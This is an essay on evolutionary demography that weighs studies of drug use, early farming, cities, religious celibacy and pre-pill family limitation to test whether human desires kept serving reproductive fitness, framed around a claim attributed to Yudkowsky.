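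Researchers also disagree about why people want drugs. One explanation, which some call the hijack model, is that drugs happen to activate brain systems that evolved to reward useful things such as food and sex. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, point out that this explanation assumes drugs were scarce in the past, which they doubt. The most popular drugs are nerve poisons that plants evolved to deter animals from eating them, and human liver enzymes show signs that selection has long maintained people's ability to break down plant poisons.

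This is good evidence that human ancestors often swallowed such poisons, but not that they sought them out. They could have taken in small amounts with ordinary food, and eating a slightly toxic leaf is quite different from smoking cured tobacco.

Hagen, Sullivan and the anthropologist Casey Roulette developed an alternative in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’* (2013). They start from the fact that plant-eating mammals eat some toxins but limit their daily intake, even of toxins new to their species. They propose that small doses can benefit an animal, for example by harming its parasites more than the animal itself, and that people may have evolved to seek such doses. If so, children and pregnant women should be more reluctant than men to use drugs, because toxins are more dangerous to a developing fetus or child. Hadza men do smoke much more than Hadza women, but custom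 could also explain the difference.

Roulette and others tested the idea on the Aka, foragers in the Congo basin who smoke heavily and often have intestinal worms. They measured a breakdown product of nicotine in the saliva of about 200 men and counted worm eggs in their stools. Men with more of the nicotine product tended to have fewer worms. Some of the men were given a drug that kills worms, and a year later the heavier smokers among them had fewer new worms. These results fit the theory, although men who smoked more might have differed in other ways that protected them. Having fewer worms is good for health, but it raises reproductive fitness only if it leads to more surviving children.

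Symons described a link among the Efe between smoking, poverty and difficulty finding a wife, which is the closest evidence to a measured loss of fitness. Tobacco may have used up time and goods that men needed to marry, or poor men may have smoked to take their minds off hunger. So nobody has shown that using tobacco, honey or acorns left people with fewer surviving children.

If the hijack model is right, however, at least one strong human desire had no useful function more than 12,000 years before the contraceptive pill, and the first misfires of this kind occurred among foragers. The weak reading of Yudkowsky's claim could still be true, since these misfires may have reduced the number of descendants only very slightly.

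### Why sicker people could have more children

People may also have domesticated plants partly because they wanted tasty or intoxicating ones, the anthropologist Leilani Lucas suggested to Scientific American. Hunger, a changing climate and a shortage of game are other possible reasons. Settling down to farm often made people less healthy. They ate fewer kinds of food and lived closer to their own waste, and in the Americas tooth decay rose sharply as maize spread. Yet farming populations grew and spread across most of the world.

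Abigail Page and others studied this puzzle among the Agta in 2016. Some Agta camps still moved often, while others had settled and taken up some farming, so the researchers could compare people from the same culture in the same period. Blood tests on 345 people showed that worms and viral infections were more common in the settled camps. More of the children there died, too. But settled women gave birth often enough that they still had more surviving children.

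For example, if settling raises births by a fifth, a mother ends up with fewer surviving children only if their survival rate falls by more than a sixth.

| Way of life | Births | Share who survive | Children who survive | Children who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Settled, slightly more deaths | 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Settled, break-even point | 6 | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
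| Settled, many more deaths | 6 | 45% | 2.7 | 3.3 |

In the second row, the settled mother has more worms and more grief than her mobile cousin, but her fitness is a tenth higher. That is a large selective advantage. If settled families kept it, they would double in number relative to their mobile neighbours in about seven generations, or less than two centuries.

The same thing happened in the Ethiopian villages with new taps, where women had more surviving children and also more malnourished children. People's motives can therefore serve fitness well even when the population is unhealthy. Shorter skeletons and rotten teeth are good evidence that early farmers had hard lives, but not that they left fewer descendants than foragers.

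Settling could increase births in several ways. A woman who doesn't have to carry her toddler from camp to camp can cope with another baby sooner, and she may have more energy to conceive. Soft foods such as porridge also let her wean earlier, so her next pregnancy tends to come sooner. The Taforalt foragers may have begun weaning early before anyone farmed. Moubtahij and colleagues found chemical signs that one infant there had started eating solid food, probably plants, before its first birthday. They note that early weaning can also increase infant deaths. One infant is too few to show a custom, but it is a hint that the link between starchy food, more births and more deaths is older than farming.

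Comparisons across many societies give a less clear result than the Agta do. In *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters*, Page, Ringen and colleagues (2024) combined data on 10,250 women from 27 small-scale societies. They estimated that by the end of her childbearing years, a woman would have 4.6 live births among hunter-gatherers, 5.6 among people who garden with simple tools and 4.1 among those who farm more intensively. The ranges overlapped so much that the data don't support the old belief that farming societies have higher fertility.

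Within the same society, women who spent more of their working time farming had more births, as expected. Page and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in farming time, roughly the gap between an average woman and one who farms more than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 0.33 more births. A one-standard-deviation increase in foraging time was associated with 0.35 fewer births, but that estimate was less certain and could be due to chance.

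This pattern probably doesn't show up in the averages for whole societies because intensive farmers also tend to have more contact with markets. Women in the societies most involved in markets had about two fewer births than women in the least involved. Labels such as "forager" are also crude, since many people hunt, garden and work for wages in the same year.

Page and her colleagues counted births, not survivors, so their study can't show on its own that farming raises fitness. If half of the extra babies died, 0.33 more births per woman would mean one more surviving child for every six women. If farming also made the other children more likely to die, there might be no gain. The researchers also observed each woman's work at only one time, often after she had already had several children, so some women may have farmed more because they had more children to feed.

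The Agta study is stronger on the first point because it counted survivors. Settled Agta also had more infections, so it is unlikely that their families were larger because healthier women were the ones who settled.

Both studies used living people, who have contact with traders, clinics and governments that no Neolithic farmer had. Still, the studies and the spread of early farmers together make it likely that farming increased fitness at first. Yudkowsky's statement that farming didn't immediately break alignment is therefore plausible on the weak reading. People who settled down because they wanted easier meals and less walking probably had more surviving children as a result, whether or not they wanted more. The evidence gives much less support to the strong reading, which requires that they had as many surviving children as they could.

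Farming's advantage over foraging could not last indefinitely, however. Once farmers had filled a valley, its food would have limited their numbers, as it had limited the foragers'. Their descendants could not easily return to foraging, because there were too many of them for the wild food to support. They might then have had the farmers' bad teeth and infections without the large surviving families of the first settlers.

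### Factory food

Today's processed food has clearly made appetite a worse guide to health. Soft drinks and packaged snacks are cheap and take little effort or risk to get, and many people consume enough of them to become obese or diabetic. According to *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations*, however, obesity and diabetes remained rare among the Hadza after some began to eat more refined food, although most still lived largely by foraging and ate little highly processed food.

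It is less clear that such food reduces the number of children people have. The heart attacks and strokes it contributes to mostly come after fifty, when women have finished having children. Obesity can do harm earlier by disrupting ovulation, making it harder to conceive and increasing the risk of miscarriage, and diabetes is becoming more common among young adults. But many people with obesity have as many children as they want, so we can't infer from these effects how much such food lowers the birth rate overall.

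Page and colleagues found that women had 0.16 fewer births for each standard deviation increase in the share of their food that came from the market. This is only weak evidence that the food itself lowers fertility. Bought food includes plain rice and flour, and women who buy more of it may also have more schooling or be more likely to work for wages. Education was associated with a larger drop of 0.47 births. Tsimane women who live near town are in better physical condition, which suggests that richer food may at first even raise fertility.

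Differences between rich countries also suggest that diet is not the main cause of low birth rates. About two in five American adults are obese, compared with fewer than one in ten in South Korea, yet American women have roughly twice as many children. This shows that other influences matter more, but obesity could still reduce fertility, since the two countries differ in many other ways.

Damage to health in later life can still reduce inclusive fitness. A woman who dies of diabetes at 55 can't help to feed her grandchildren, as Hadza grandmothers do. But grandchildren who have medical care and enough food will probably survive to adulthood without her help.

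Although the desire for sweets no longer serves health, it is therefore a poor example of a desire that no longer serves fitness. A couple with a sugary diet and five children have more descendants than a slim couple who use contraception and have one child.

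## Cities, elites and celibacy in agrarian states

Once farmers could grow more than they ate, some people could live in cities, and villagers moved there for wages, a trade or new company. John Graunt, who studied London's death records in the seventeenth century, thought that long-settled Londoners lived nearly as long as country people, but that newcomers and children did not. If he was right, the wish for a better living led people to a place where they and their children were more likely to die. Agrarian states also had nobles without heirs, servants who never married, and monks. Even before modern technology, any of these people may have left fewer descendants than they could have.

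### London's shortage of births

London grew from about 400,000 people in 1650 to 675,000 in 1750, or about 2,750 a year. *Modelling regional imbalances in English plebeian migration to late eighteenth-century London* cites the historian Tony Wrigley's 1967 estimate that this growth required net migration of over 8,000 people a year. By that estimate, deaths in the city must have exceeded births by more than 5,000 a year.

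Wrigley also estimated that London's high death rate cancelled half of England's natural growth (the surplus of births over deaths), according to *Infant-feeding practices and infant survival by familial wealth in London, 1752–1812*. That growth was already small. Suppose couples outside London raised an average of 2.3 children to adulthood, 0.3 more than they needed to replace themselves. If London cancelled half of that surplus, the national average would fall to 2.15, a loss of about 7%.

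In 1978 Allan Sharlin offered a different explanation for the missing births, which de Vries summarises in *Life, Death, and Migration in the Early Modern City*. Sharlin thought that settled townspeople, who had citizens' rights and belonged to guilds, had enough children to replace themselves. But town rules and customs kept most servants, apprentices and casual labourers from the countryside from marrying. These migrants died in the city but had hardly any children there. The invented figures below show how they alone could make deaths exceed births.

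| Group | People | Births a year | Deaths a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled residents | 7,000 | 245 | 231 | +14 |
| Unmarried migrants | 3,000 | 15 | 75 | −60 |
| Whole city | 10,000 | 260 | 306 | −46 |

A historian who had only the totals would conclude that the city was too deadly to sustain itself, although its settled families were growing.

De Vries writes that Sharlin's thesis has been waiting for a proper test ever since. But London's Quakers provide strong evidence against it as a full explanation. This Protestant sect kept unusually good records of births and deaths, and its London members were fairly well off. Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, reports that only about half of the Quaker children born in London in the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries reached the age of ten. Between 1700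 and 1749 their life expectancy at birth was as low as 21 years. In London as a whole, up to 35% of babies died in their first year in the early eighteenth century, compared with just under 20% nationally. A surplus of unmarried servants can't account for these deaths, because the children were born in the city.

Settled families could still have replaced themselves if they had enough babies, but historians disagree about whether they did. De Vries quotes a French team who thought it obvious that townspeople had many children, and a historian of Spain who thought it well known that married couples had fewer children in towns than in the country. One reason to expect more births in towns is that many mothers there didn't breastfeed for long. Some lost the baby early and others sent it to a village wet nurse, so they conceived again sooner.

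Davenport describes this custom in the London parish of St Martin in the Fields, where about 40% of infants in the richest tenth of families were sent away to wet nurses in the mid-eighteenth century. Wealthier families' babies there were more likely to die in their first year than poorer families' babies. So although rich people in England generally had more surviving children, some of their spending reduced each baby's chance of survival.

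Davenport's evidence also supports Graunt on newcomers. Most people born in London caught smallpox as children, so the adults who died of it were mainly recent arrivals without immunity. Young adults made up a fifth of the city's smallpox burials in the mid-eighteenth century. But married couples who had long lived in London could expect to live about as many years after thirty as country people.

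Wrigley's view that the city was deadly is therefore at least partly right for London. Sharlin's explanation may account for more of the deficit in smaller towns with strict guilds.

English towns became much safer after about 1750, especially for babies. By the mid-nineteenth century, even Liverpool and Manchester, which were notorious for disease, had more births than deaths. Moving to a large English city was probably worse for a person's fitness in 1720 than in 1850, which counts against the idea that industry made cities harmful.

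### Whether migrants would have done better at home

An excess of deaths in London doesn't show that moving there left anyone with fewer descendants. We would also need to know how many children the migrants would have had if they had stayed in their villages, where many had poor prospects. A younger son might have no land, and a labourer's daughter might have no savings to marry on.

A young woman is deciding whether to go to London as a maid. The figures in this example are invented, but the survival rates are roughly those of the time.

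| Her situation | Chance that she lives to marry | Births if she marries | Share who grow up | Expected surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, good prospects | 85% | 5 | 65% | 2.8 |
| Stays, poor prospects | 50% | 5 | 65% | 1.6 |
| Goes to London | 60% | 5.5 | 50% | 1.7 |

Moving reduces a woman's expected number of children by over a third if she could have married well at home, but doesn't reduce it if she had little chance of marrying there. The same desire for wages and a husband can therefore lower one woman's fitness without changing another's.

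By leaving a crowded farm or sending money home, she may also help her brother marry sooner, and any extra nieces and nephews count toward her inclusive fitness.

Nobody seems to have measured the difference. The standard way to study past families is to link the baptisms, marriages and burials of the same people in one parish, and people who move disappear from these records. De Vries notes that in 14 English studies, about three-quarters of attempts to reconstruct a family lacked a baptism record for the husband, the wife or both.

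A good study would compare people who moved to a city with their siblings who stayed behind. Even then, those who moved might have been unusual. Davenport reports that migrants to London were more likely than other English people to be able to sign their names, and may have been taller. Such people might have raised larger families than their siblings wherever they lived, which would hide some of the city's harm.

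### Childless Romans

Childlessness among the rich is harder to blame on poverty, since they had better marriage prospects than a labourer's daughter. Roman writers complained about it for generations. In 131 BC the censor Metellus, an official responsible for public morals, gave a speech urging men to marry, and the emperor Augustus later had it read to the Senate. Around AD 100 the letter-writer Pliny the Younger wrote that many people thought even one child a burden because childlessness was so rewarding, by which he meant the gifts and attention that fortune-hunters gave to rich people without heirs.

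Augustus tried to change this with laws in 18 BC and AD 9. Unmarried people of marriageable age could not take inheritances from outside their close family, and married people without children could take only half. Fathers advanced faster in public office, and a freeborn woman with three children no longer needed a male legal guardian. The historian Cassius Dio writes that when Augustus assembled the equestrians, the rank below senators, in AD 9, the bachelors outnumbered the married men. Dio adds that the two consuls the second law was named after had no wives or children.

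The laws are good evidence that Augustus thought the upper classes were having too few children. They also suggest that he didn't expect rich Romans to want large families for their own sake, since he offered them money and careers for having children. That is evidence that the Roman elite would have failed the aim test.

But the laws don't show how many children rich Romans had, and nobody has a census of senators' families. Rulers may think births are too few because they want more officers and taxpayers, or because they disapprove of how the young behave.

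The disappearance of famous names from the lists of consuls doesn't prove low fertility either. If half of all children died before adulthood and half were girls, each birth had a one-in-four chance of producing a son who grew up. A couple with four births would have no surviving son about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), so many families would lose the male line in every generation even if they had children as fast as they could.

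Pliny married more than once and had no surviving children, but he did not avoid parenthood as some Romans did. His young wife miscarried, and he wrote of how much they had hoped for a child. The emperor Trajan had granted him the legal privileges of a father of three.

In Roman Egypt, where better records survive, ordinary people seem to have had many children. Census returns suggest that women who lived through their childbearing years had about six births each. The empire had only about 600 senators among more than 50 million people, so even if every senator had been childless, average fitness would have barely changed.

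### Women who never married

Far more people went childless in north-western Europe because they never married. In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal divided Europe along a line from Trieste to St Petersburg. East of it, nearly all women married, usually young. West of it, women commonly married in their mid-twenties, and 10% to 20% never married. In 1900, about 19% of Swedish women in their late forties had never married, compared with about 1% in Bulgaria. Sweden had begun to industrialise by then, but Hajnal traced the western pattern back to at least the seventeenth century.

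Few unmarried women had children, and the children they did have were more likely to die young. If 15% of women have no children and everyone else's families stay the same size, the average number of children per woman falls by 15%. Late marriage probably prevented even more births, because it affected most women. A woman who marries at 25 instead of 18 loses seven years in which she could have had two or three babies.

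Many of these women would have liked to marry. In much of the region, custom required a couple to set up their own household, so young people spent years in service saving for one. When wages fell, fewer could afford one. Guilds forbade apprentices to marry, and English parish officials sometimes discouraged poor couples because the parish might have to support their children.

Still, poverty alone can't explain the pattern, since equally poor couples east of Hajnal's line married young and often moved in with the husband's parents. An English couple who married at nineteen and lived in one room might have lost half their children and still raised three or four. Couples who waited until they could live decently gave up descendants for comfort, respectability or independence from their parents. If they could have married sooner, they failed the optimum test even without new technology.

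An unmarried woman could still raise her inclusive fitness by helping her relatives. But nieces and nephews are half as closely related to her as her own children would be, so she would have had to help four extra ones survive to make up for two surviving children of her own. A few aunts may have managed that, but it seems unlikely that one woman in seven did.

### Monks and their brothers

Celibate people, such as monks, might make up for having no children by raising many nieces and nephews. Pinker mentions this explanation in his essay for Discover but finds it strained. Anthropologists have since tested a version of it in Tibetan villages.

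In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) studied villages in Gansu, in western China, where people farm and keep yaks and sheep. Until recently, many families there sent a son, usually not the eldest, to the local monastery. In 2017 they surveyed 530 households in 21 villages and built family trees covering 3,591 living people, including 268 monks. If half of those people were male, about one male in seven was a monk.

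The study compared men born in the same decade, adjusting for village, distance from the county capital, and the number of yaks each household owned. Men with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as only sons. A monk does not inherit from his parents, so the most likely explanation is that his brother gets a larger share of the herd and land. Men with a monk son also had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one.

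Whether that makes celibacy worthwhile depends on whose fitness one counts. Let *c* be the number of children the monk would have had, and *b* the number of extra children his brothers have because he became a monk. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they come out ahead if

*b* > *c*

The monk is half as closely related to a brother's child as to his own. In the simplest case, with full brothers and no effect on other relatives, he comes out ahead only if

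*b* > 2*c*

Micheletti and colleagues derived conditions like these from a fuller model, which also allows for men who move away and for competition with neighbours. In that model, selection never favours celibacy alone, because the chance to marry that a celibate man gives up may go to any man in the village. His celibacy has to help his own brothers in particular. The model also predicts that monks will remain a minority, since having a monk in the family helps a man less once his rivals have one too.

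### Does the gain cover the loss?

Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that a benefit to a monk's brother doesn't necessarily give their parents more grandchildren. Suppose all sons would have the same number of children if none became a monk. If one of two sons becomes a monk and the other has 1.75 times as many children as a result, the parents have 12.5% fewer grandchildren. With three sons, one monk would give the parents about 17% more, because two brothers would each have 1.75 times as many children. But the government had limited local families to three children since the late 1980s, so few families would have had three sons.

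Micheletti, Ge and colleagues replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023) that lay sons do not all have the same number of children on average. First-born men with a brother averaged 1.08 children, compared with 0.45 for younger brothers. Among 134 first-born men with just one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. The table applies both sets of assumptions to a family with two sons.

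| Assumption | Grandchildren if both are laymen | Grandchildren if the younger is a monk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal brothers, gain of 1.75 times (von Pein and colleagues) | 2.00 units | 1.75 units |
| Unequal brothers, gain of 1.59 times (figures from the reply) | 1.53 | 1.72 |

By the reply's figures, the monk gives up 0.45 of a child and his brother has 0.64 more, so their parents gain about 0.19 of a grandchild. The monk himself still loses, because his brother's extra children count as only 0.32 of a child of his own.

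Even the parents' gain is doubtful. The men in the sample were born between 1961 and 2000, so the youngest were about 17 when surveyed, and younger brothers had less time to start families than their elder brothers. If the younger brothers eventually caught up, the parents would have done better to keep both sons at home.

A direct test is to compare how many grandchildren men with and without a monk son had. Von Pein and colleagues asked for this comparison among men with at least two sons, because families with only one rarely sent him to a monastery. When Micheletti and colleagues ran it on 236 men, those with a monk son had about 14% more grandchildren, but the uncertainty ranged from 14% fewer to 51% more (*p* = 0.361). A moderate loss is therefore about as consistent with the data as a large gain. Micheletti and colleagues argue that having a monk son at least doesn't appear to reduce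 a man's number of grandchildren. That fairly describes the estimate, but 236 men are too few to rule out a reduction.

They also say that if the practice had reached a stable level, parents of monks should have the same number of grandchildren as other parents. This does follow from their model, but it makes the idea difficult to refute, since both a gain and no difference would fit it.

The parents' motives are easier to establish than their fitness. Tibetan families have said that they sent sons to monasteries to keep a herd undivided, to earn religious merit, because they were too poor to support the boy, or because he had recovered from an illness. None of these reasons required parents to think about grandchildren. The boys usually entered between the ages of seven and ten, so their own wishes probably had little influence on the decision. A monk's childlessness is therefore poor evidence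 that his own desires failed to serve reproduction, and better evidence of how far parents could override them.

The wider pattern fits the idea that families use celibacy to limit competition between siblings. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) compared 352 societies and found that celibacy was rare overall, but more common where marriage was monogamous and people inherited land. Monks were more likely than nuns where the groom's family paid for a marriage, and there was weaker evidence that nuns were more likely where the bride's family paid. But the study did not measure competition between siblings or count the siblings' children. Parents who only wanted to save money on marriage payments would produce the same pattern, whether or not they ended up with more grandchildren.

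Noble families in Venice often let only one son marry, to keep their fortunes whole, and put daughters into convents, which required a smaller dowry than marriage. By one estimate, over half of the city's noblewomen were nuns in the late sixteenth century. The number of noblemen then fell by about half before the republic ended in 1797, even though Venice had sold noble rank to new families. A family that allowed only one marriage died out if that marriage produced no surviving son. Some of the unmarried brothers had children with women of lower rank, but the state did not count these children as nobles, so the men's loss of fitness was smaller than the decline suggests. Still, many of these families probably left fewer descendants because they protected their wealth this way.

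### How many people this affected

Monks and nuns were a small minority in most places, and nobles were rarer still. On the eve of the Reformation, perhaps one Englishman in fifty belonged to a religious order, a far smaller share than in the Tibetan villages.

Cities held more people. De Vries estimates that 9.6% of Europeans lived in towns of at least 5,000 inhabitants in 1500, 12.4% in 1700 and 15% in 1800. London had about 11% of England's people in 1700, and many others spent a few years there before going home. Not all of them had fewer descendants because they lived in a city, and some would have stayed single in their villages anyway.

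In north-western Europe, 10–20% of women never married. They were about 5–10% of all adults there, a smaller share than townspeople, but nearly all of them were childless. Many were also servants in towns, so the two groups overlap and their shares can't be added. Europe west of Hajnal's line had at most about one in eight of the world's people in 1700. Far more people lived in China and India, where almost every woman married, most in their teens or soon after.

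## Smaller families before modern contraceptives

Even in north-western Europe most women married, and the size of their families then depended on what happened within marriage. In France, many couples began to have fewer children about two centuries before the pill. This is evidence against the view that modern contraceptives broke the link between people's motives and their fitness, because on that view couples should not have limited their families until those contraceptives went on sale.

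### The older methods

Rotering and Bras (2015), in *With the Help of Kin?*, list the usual ways couples in nineteenth-century north-western Europe limited births: long breastfeeding, temporary or permanent abstinence, withdrawal and, less often, abortion. None required a manufactured device, and withdrawal is at least as old as the Book of Genesis, in which Onan practises it. Linen and animal-gut condoms existed in the eighteenth century, but Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, notes that they were expensive and uncommon.

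Breastfeeding can space births but can't end childbearing, because its effect on ovulation wears off. Complete abstinence always works, but the couple has to give up sex, and abortion put the woman's life at risk. Nobody measured how well withdrawal worked in the past. Today about 20 in 100 couples who rely on it conceive within a year, compared with about 85 in 100 who use nothing and 7 in 100 who use the pill.

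A method that fails one couple in five each year can still make a large difference to family size. Suppose a woman marries at 25, has three children by 31 and remains fertile until 40. If the couple use no contraception after the third child, she will have another baby about every two and a half years, and 6.6 births in all. If they use withdrawal with today's failure rate, they will take about four and a half years on average to conceive. Allowing for pregnancy and the infertile months after a birth, she will have a baby about every six years, and 4.5 in all. With the pill, she would have about 3.6. In this example, withdrawal therefore prevents about two births and the pill about three.

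### The English dispute

Couples may know of a method for limiting births without using it. In the 1970s the historical demographers John Knodel and Etienne van de Walle concluded that European couples before the demographic transition had no target family size and accepted as many children "as God sends".

Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2017), in *Malthus in the Bedroom*, challenged this view for England, using records of 15,845 families in 26 parishes between 1540 and 1850. They compared the time from each birth to the next conception with the real wage (what a wage could buy) and with the number of the couple's children still alive. When real wages were one standard deviation higher, couples conceived about 10% faster. This was true of poor and middling families but not rich ones. Wages had no detectable effect on when women had their last child.

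The effect of family size looked much stronger. With two living children, a woman's chance of conceiving in any given period was 52% lower than with one, and with six or more it was 94% lower. Cinnirella and his co-authors got these figures by comparing each woman only with herself at other times. Very fertile women have both short gaps between births and large families, so a comparison between women could hide any effort to slow childbearing.

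In *Randomness in the Bedroom*, Clark and Cummins (2019) argued that the result was an artifact of this method. Women with six children were still having a baby every two or three years. If having six children had cut their chance of conceiving so much, the same women would have given birth every month or two when they had only one child. Clark and Cummins also applied the method to a simulated population in which family size had no effect on births, and it still indicated strong birth control. After each birth, the family is larger and the mother is unlikely to conceive for a while, so the method can misclassify this delay as a decision to wait.

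Another, simpler check compared women who had married at 15 to 17 with women who had married at 24 to 26. At age thirty, the first group had 4.3 living children on average and the second had 1.7. If couples with many children had been limiting births, the first group should have had fewer babies over the next five years, but the two groups had babies at about the same rate.

In *Further Evidence of Within-Marriage Fertility Control in Pre-Transitional England* (Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf, 2019), the original team tried three other models that did not compare each woman with herself. They still found longer gaps between births in larger families, but the effect was much smaller. In one model, couples in the last quarter of their childbearing were 37% less likely to conceive in a given period than couples in the first quarter. That model uses the family's final size, which depends on the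 gaps, and they admit that this could bias the result. Another model accounted for differences in fertility by grouping couples by how quickly they had their first child. The effect remained, although the timing of a first birth also depends partly on luck.

### Twins as an experiment

Twin births offer a better test, because couples could not plan them. *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations* (Clark, Cummins and Curtis, 2020) examines what happened after a woman had twins. If couples had as many children as they could, twins would add one more child to the family. If they wanted a certain number of living children, twins would bring them closer to it, and they would have fewer births later.

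Twins died more often than other children, so even couples with a target would have had some extra births. Let *s* be the chance that a single child reaches fourteen, *t* the chance for a twin, and *N* the number of surviving children a couple wants. Without twins they need *N*/*s* births on average. With one pair of twins they need

2 + (*N* − 2*t*)/*s* = *N*/*s* + 2(1 − *t*/*s*)

so the twins add 2(1 − *t*/*s*) births. The exception is a couple whose twins arrive at what they meant to be their last birth, who end up with one extra. If *f* is the share of births that are the last planned one, the average number of extra births is

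2(1 − *t*/*s*)(1 − *f*) + *f*

For English couples who married between 1730 and 1879, *s* was 0.65, *t* was 0.55 and *f* was 0.17, which gives 0.43. Clark and his co-authors then compared mothers of twins with other mothers of the same age and with the same number of previous births.

| Population | Extra births expected if all couples had a target | Extra births observed |
|---|---|---|
| France, before 1789 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
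| England, marriages before 1880 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Québec, before 1835 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| England, 26 parishes, 1538–1826 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| England, 1900–1949 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

In the first three populations, couples had almost exactly one extra birth, as they would if none of them had a target. In twentieth-century England, where many couples were limiting their families, the figure was clearly below one.

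The result is ambiguous in the 26 parishes that Cinnirella and colleagues studied. Twin births did not increase the number of surviving children, which is what one would expect if couples were aiming for a particular number. But many of these "twins" were probably ordinary siblings baptised on the same day. Only 59% of the pairs were of the same sex, compared with about 70% expected for real twins. Counting ordinary siblings as twins makes it look as if couples were limiting births.

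The test could also miss a minority of couples who had a target number of children. In England and in France before 1789, this minority could have been as large as 35% of couples, while in Québec the limit was about 5%. Clark and colleagues mention other research that found signs of family limitation before 1850 among the people with the most choice, including aristocrats in France, Florence and Milan and the bourgeoisie of Geneva.

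The twin test would detect couples who stopped having children early and also couples who left longer gaps because they had more children. In Québec, women conceived again about as soon after twins as after a single baby. But the test can't detect couples who waited because times were hard. Both teams could therefore be right, since English couples may have put off a birth when bread was expensive without having a final number of children in mind.

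Clark and colleagues would find it odd if couples could delay births when the harvest was bad but didn't do so when they already had many children. This seems less odd if the method was abstinence, which a couple may accept for one bad winter but not for ten years. The delays may also not have been deliberate, since hungry women conceive less easily and men may leave home to look for work. The delays were longer in families with more children, which Cinnirella and colleagues take as evidence that they were deliberate. But mothers with more children may also have had less to eat in bad years.

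Whatever the cause, the delays had little effect on fitness. A change in wages of one and a half standard deviations shifted the next conception by about 54 days, and the average gap between births was 924 days, so a bad year reduced a couple's births by about one-seventeenth of a birth. Late marriage reduced English fertility far more. Once married, most English couples seem to have done little to limit their families before 1880, although they could all have used withdrawal.

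### France from about 1760

French couples were the first to have fewer children. Historians once had only studies of a few dozen villages, which dated the start of the decline to the 1770s. Blanc counted the children in the families of 31,553 people, using family trees posted on geni.com that he checked against censuses and other records. He dates the start to about 1760. Within forty years, the average Frenchwoman was having three and a half children, while the average Englishwoman was having almost six.

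The village records show a smaller fall, from 5.3 births per marriage before the Revolution of 1789 to 4.7 in the decades after it. Villages probably changed more slowly than towns. People who build family trees may also miss their ancestors' siblings who died as babies, although that should affect English trees as much as French ones. Both the village records and the family trees show births falling at roughly the same time.

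French couples probably limited births mainly by withdrawal. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "nature gets cheated even in the villages". Withdrawal was not new, so something else must explain why so many more couples began to use it. France was poorer and less literate than England and Wales. In 1750 its literacy rate was half theirs, and it took another century to reach the income per person they already had.

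Blanc argues that families became smaller because the Catholic Church lost its hold over people's lives. The Church condemned withdrawal as a sin and taught that the purpose of marriage was to have children. During the eighteenth century, people in Provence, once among the most religious regions of France, began to leave religious language out of their wills and stop paying for perpetual masses for their souls.

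Blanc compares regions by how many of their priests refused the oath of loyalty that the revolutionary state demanded in 1791. He takes widespread refusal as a sign that the Church was still strong. Fertility fell more than a century later where many priests refused than where most swore the oath. The difference between secular Provence and Catholic Brittany was as large as that between France and England. Before 1760, fertility was unrelated to how priests would later respond to the oath, so the regions where many refused had not always had larger families. The children of migrants also followed the fertility pattern of the place their parents came from, even when compared with people of other origins born in the same district.

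This is strong evidence that religion was involved, but it doesn't settle which change came first. The oath came thirty years after the decline began. Some couples may have started using withdrawal because they no longer feared the priest, while others may have avoided the priest because they didn't want to confess to using it. Migrants also bring habits and ideas unrelated to religion, such as when to wean a child or how to divide a farm.

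Inheritance may also have played a part. Blanc cites research finding that the Revolution's new inheritance rules helped keep fertility falling, although they came too late to start the decline. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2026), by the economists Paula Gobbi, Anne Hannusch and Pauline Rossi, examines the role of family institutions such as inheritance rules worldwide. In a new version of his paper, Blanc (2026) still attributes the French decline to secularisation.

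Blanc calculates that France would now have more than 250 million people if its population had grown as fast as England's since 1750. This is a rough guide at best, because England had coal and ready access to food from abroad, and with so many births France would probably have lost more people to hunger and emigration.

### The rest of Europe before the pill

Other countries followed about a century later. Among the Dutch couples Rotering and Bras studied, women born before 1860 had 5.7 living children on average and those born after 1900 had 2.9. The average gap between births grew only from 26.4 to 28.8 months, so longer spacing can explain only a little of the fall. Most of it came from couples who stopped having children earlier.

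By the early 1930s, birth rates in England and Sweden implied fewer than two children per woman, almost thirty years before the pill. Rubber condoms and diaphragms were on sale by then and must have helped, but many British couples still relied on withdrawal.

The last column below estimates the effect on fitness. It is the average number of births per marriage multiplied by the share of children who reached fourteen, based on figures from Clark and colleagues.

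| Population | Births | Share who reached 14 | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, before 1789 | 5.3 | 71% | 3.8 |
| France, after 1789 | 4.7 | 70% | 3.3 |
| England, marriages before 1880 | 6.0 | 65% | 3.9 |
| England, 1900–1949 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

French couples raised about 14% fewer children after the change than before it, and English couples about 21% fewer. But better child survival meant that English couples could have raised more children than before. At the survival rates of 1900–1949, a couple with six births would have raised 5.4 children, so couples with 3.4 births raised 43% fewer than they could have. The gap might be somewhat smaller, because larger families might have lost more children to illness or poverty. Still, much of it arose because fewer children died and couples did not respond by raising more.

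### When richer people began to have fewer children

Before the demographic transition, higher-status people had about 17% more children than others, and afterwards they had about 30% fewer (Scheidel, Skirbekk and Kohler, 2006, *From large, wealthy families to childless success?*). After the reversal, people who got what they wanted in life were likely to leave fewer descendants than their neighbours. This fails the correlation test, which a general fall in births does not, so it counts against even the weak reading of the historical claim for that period.

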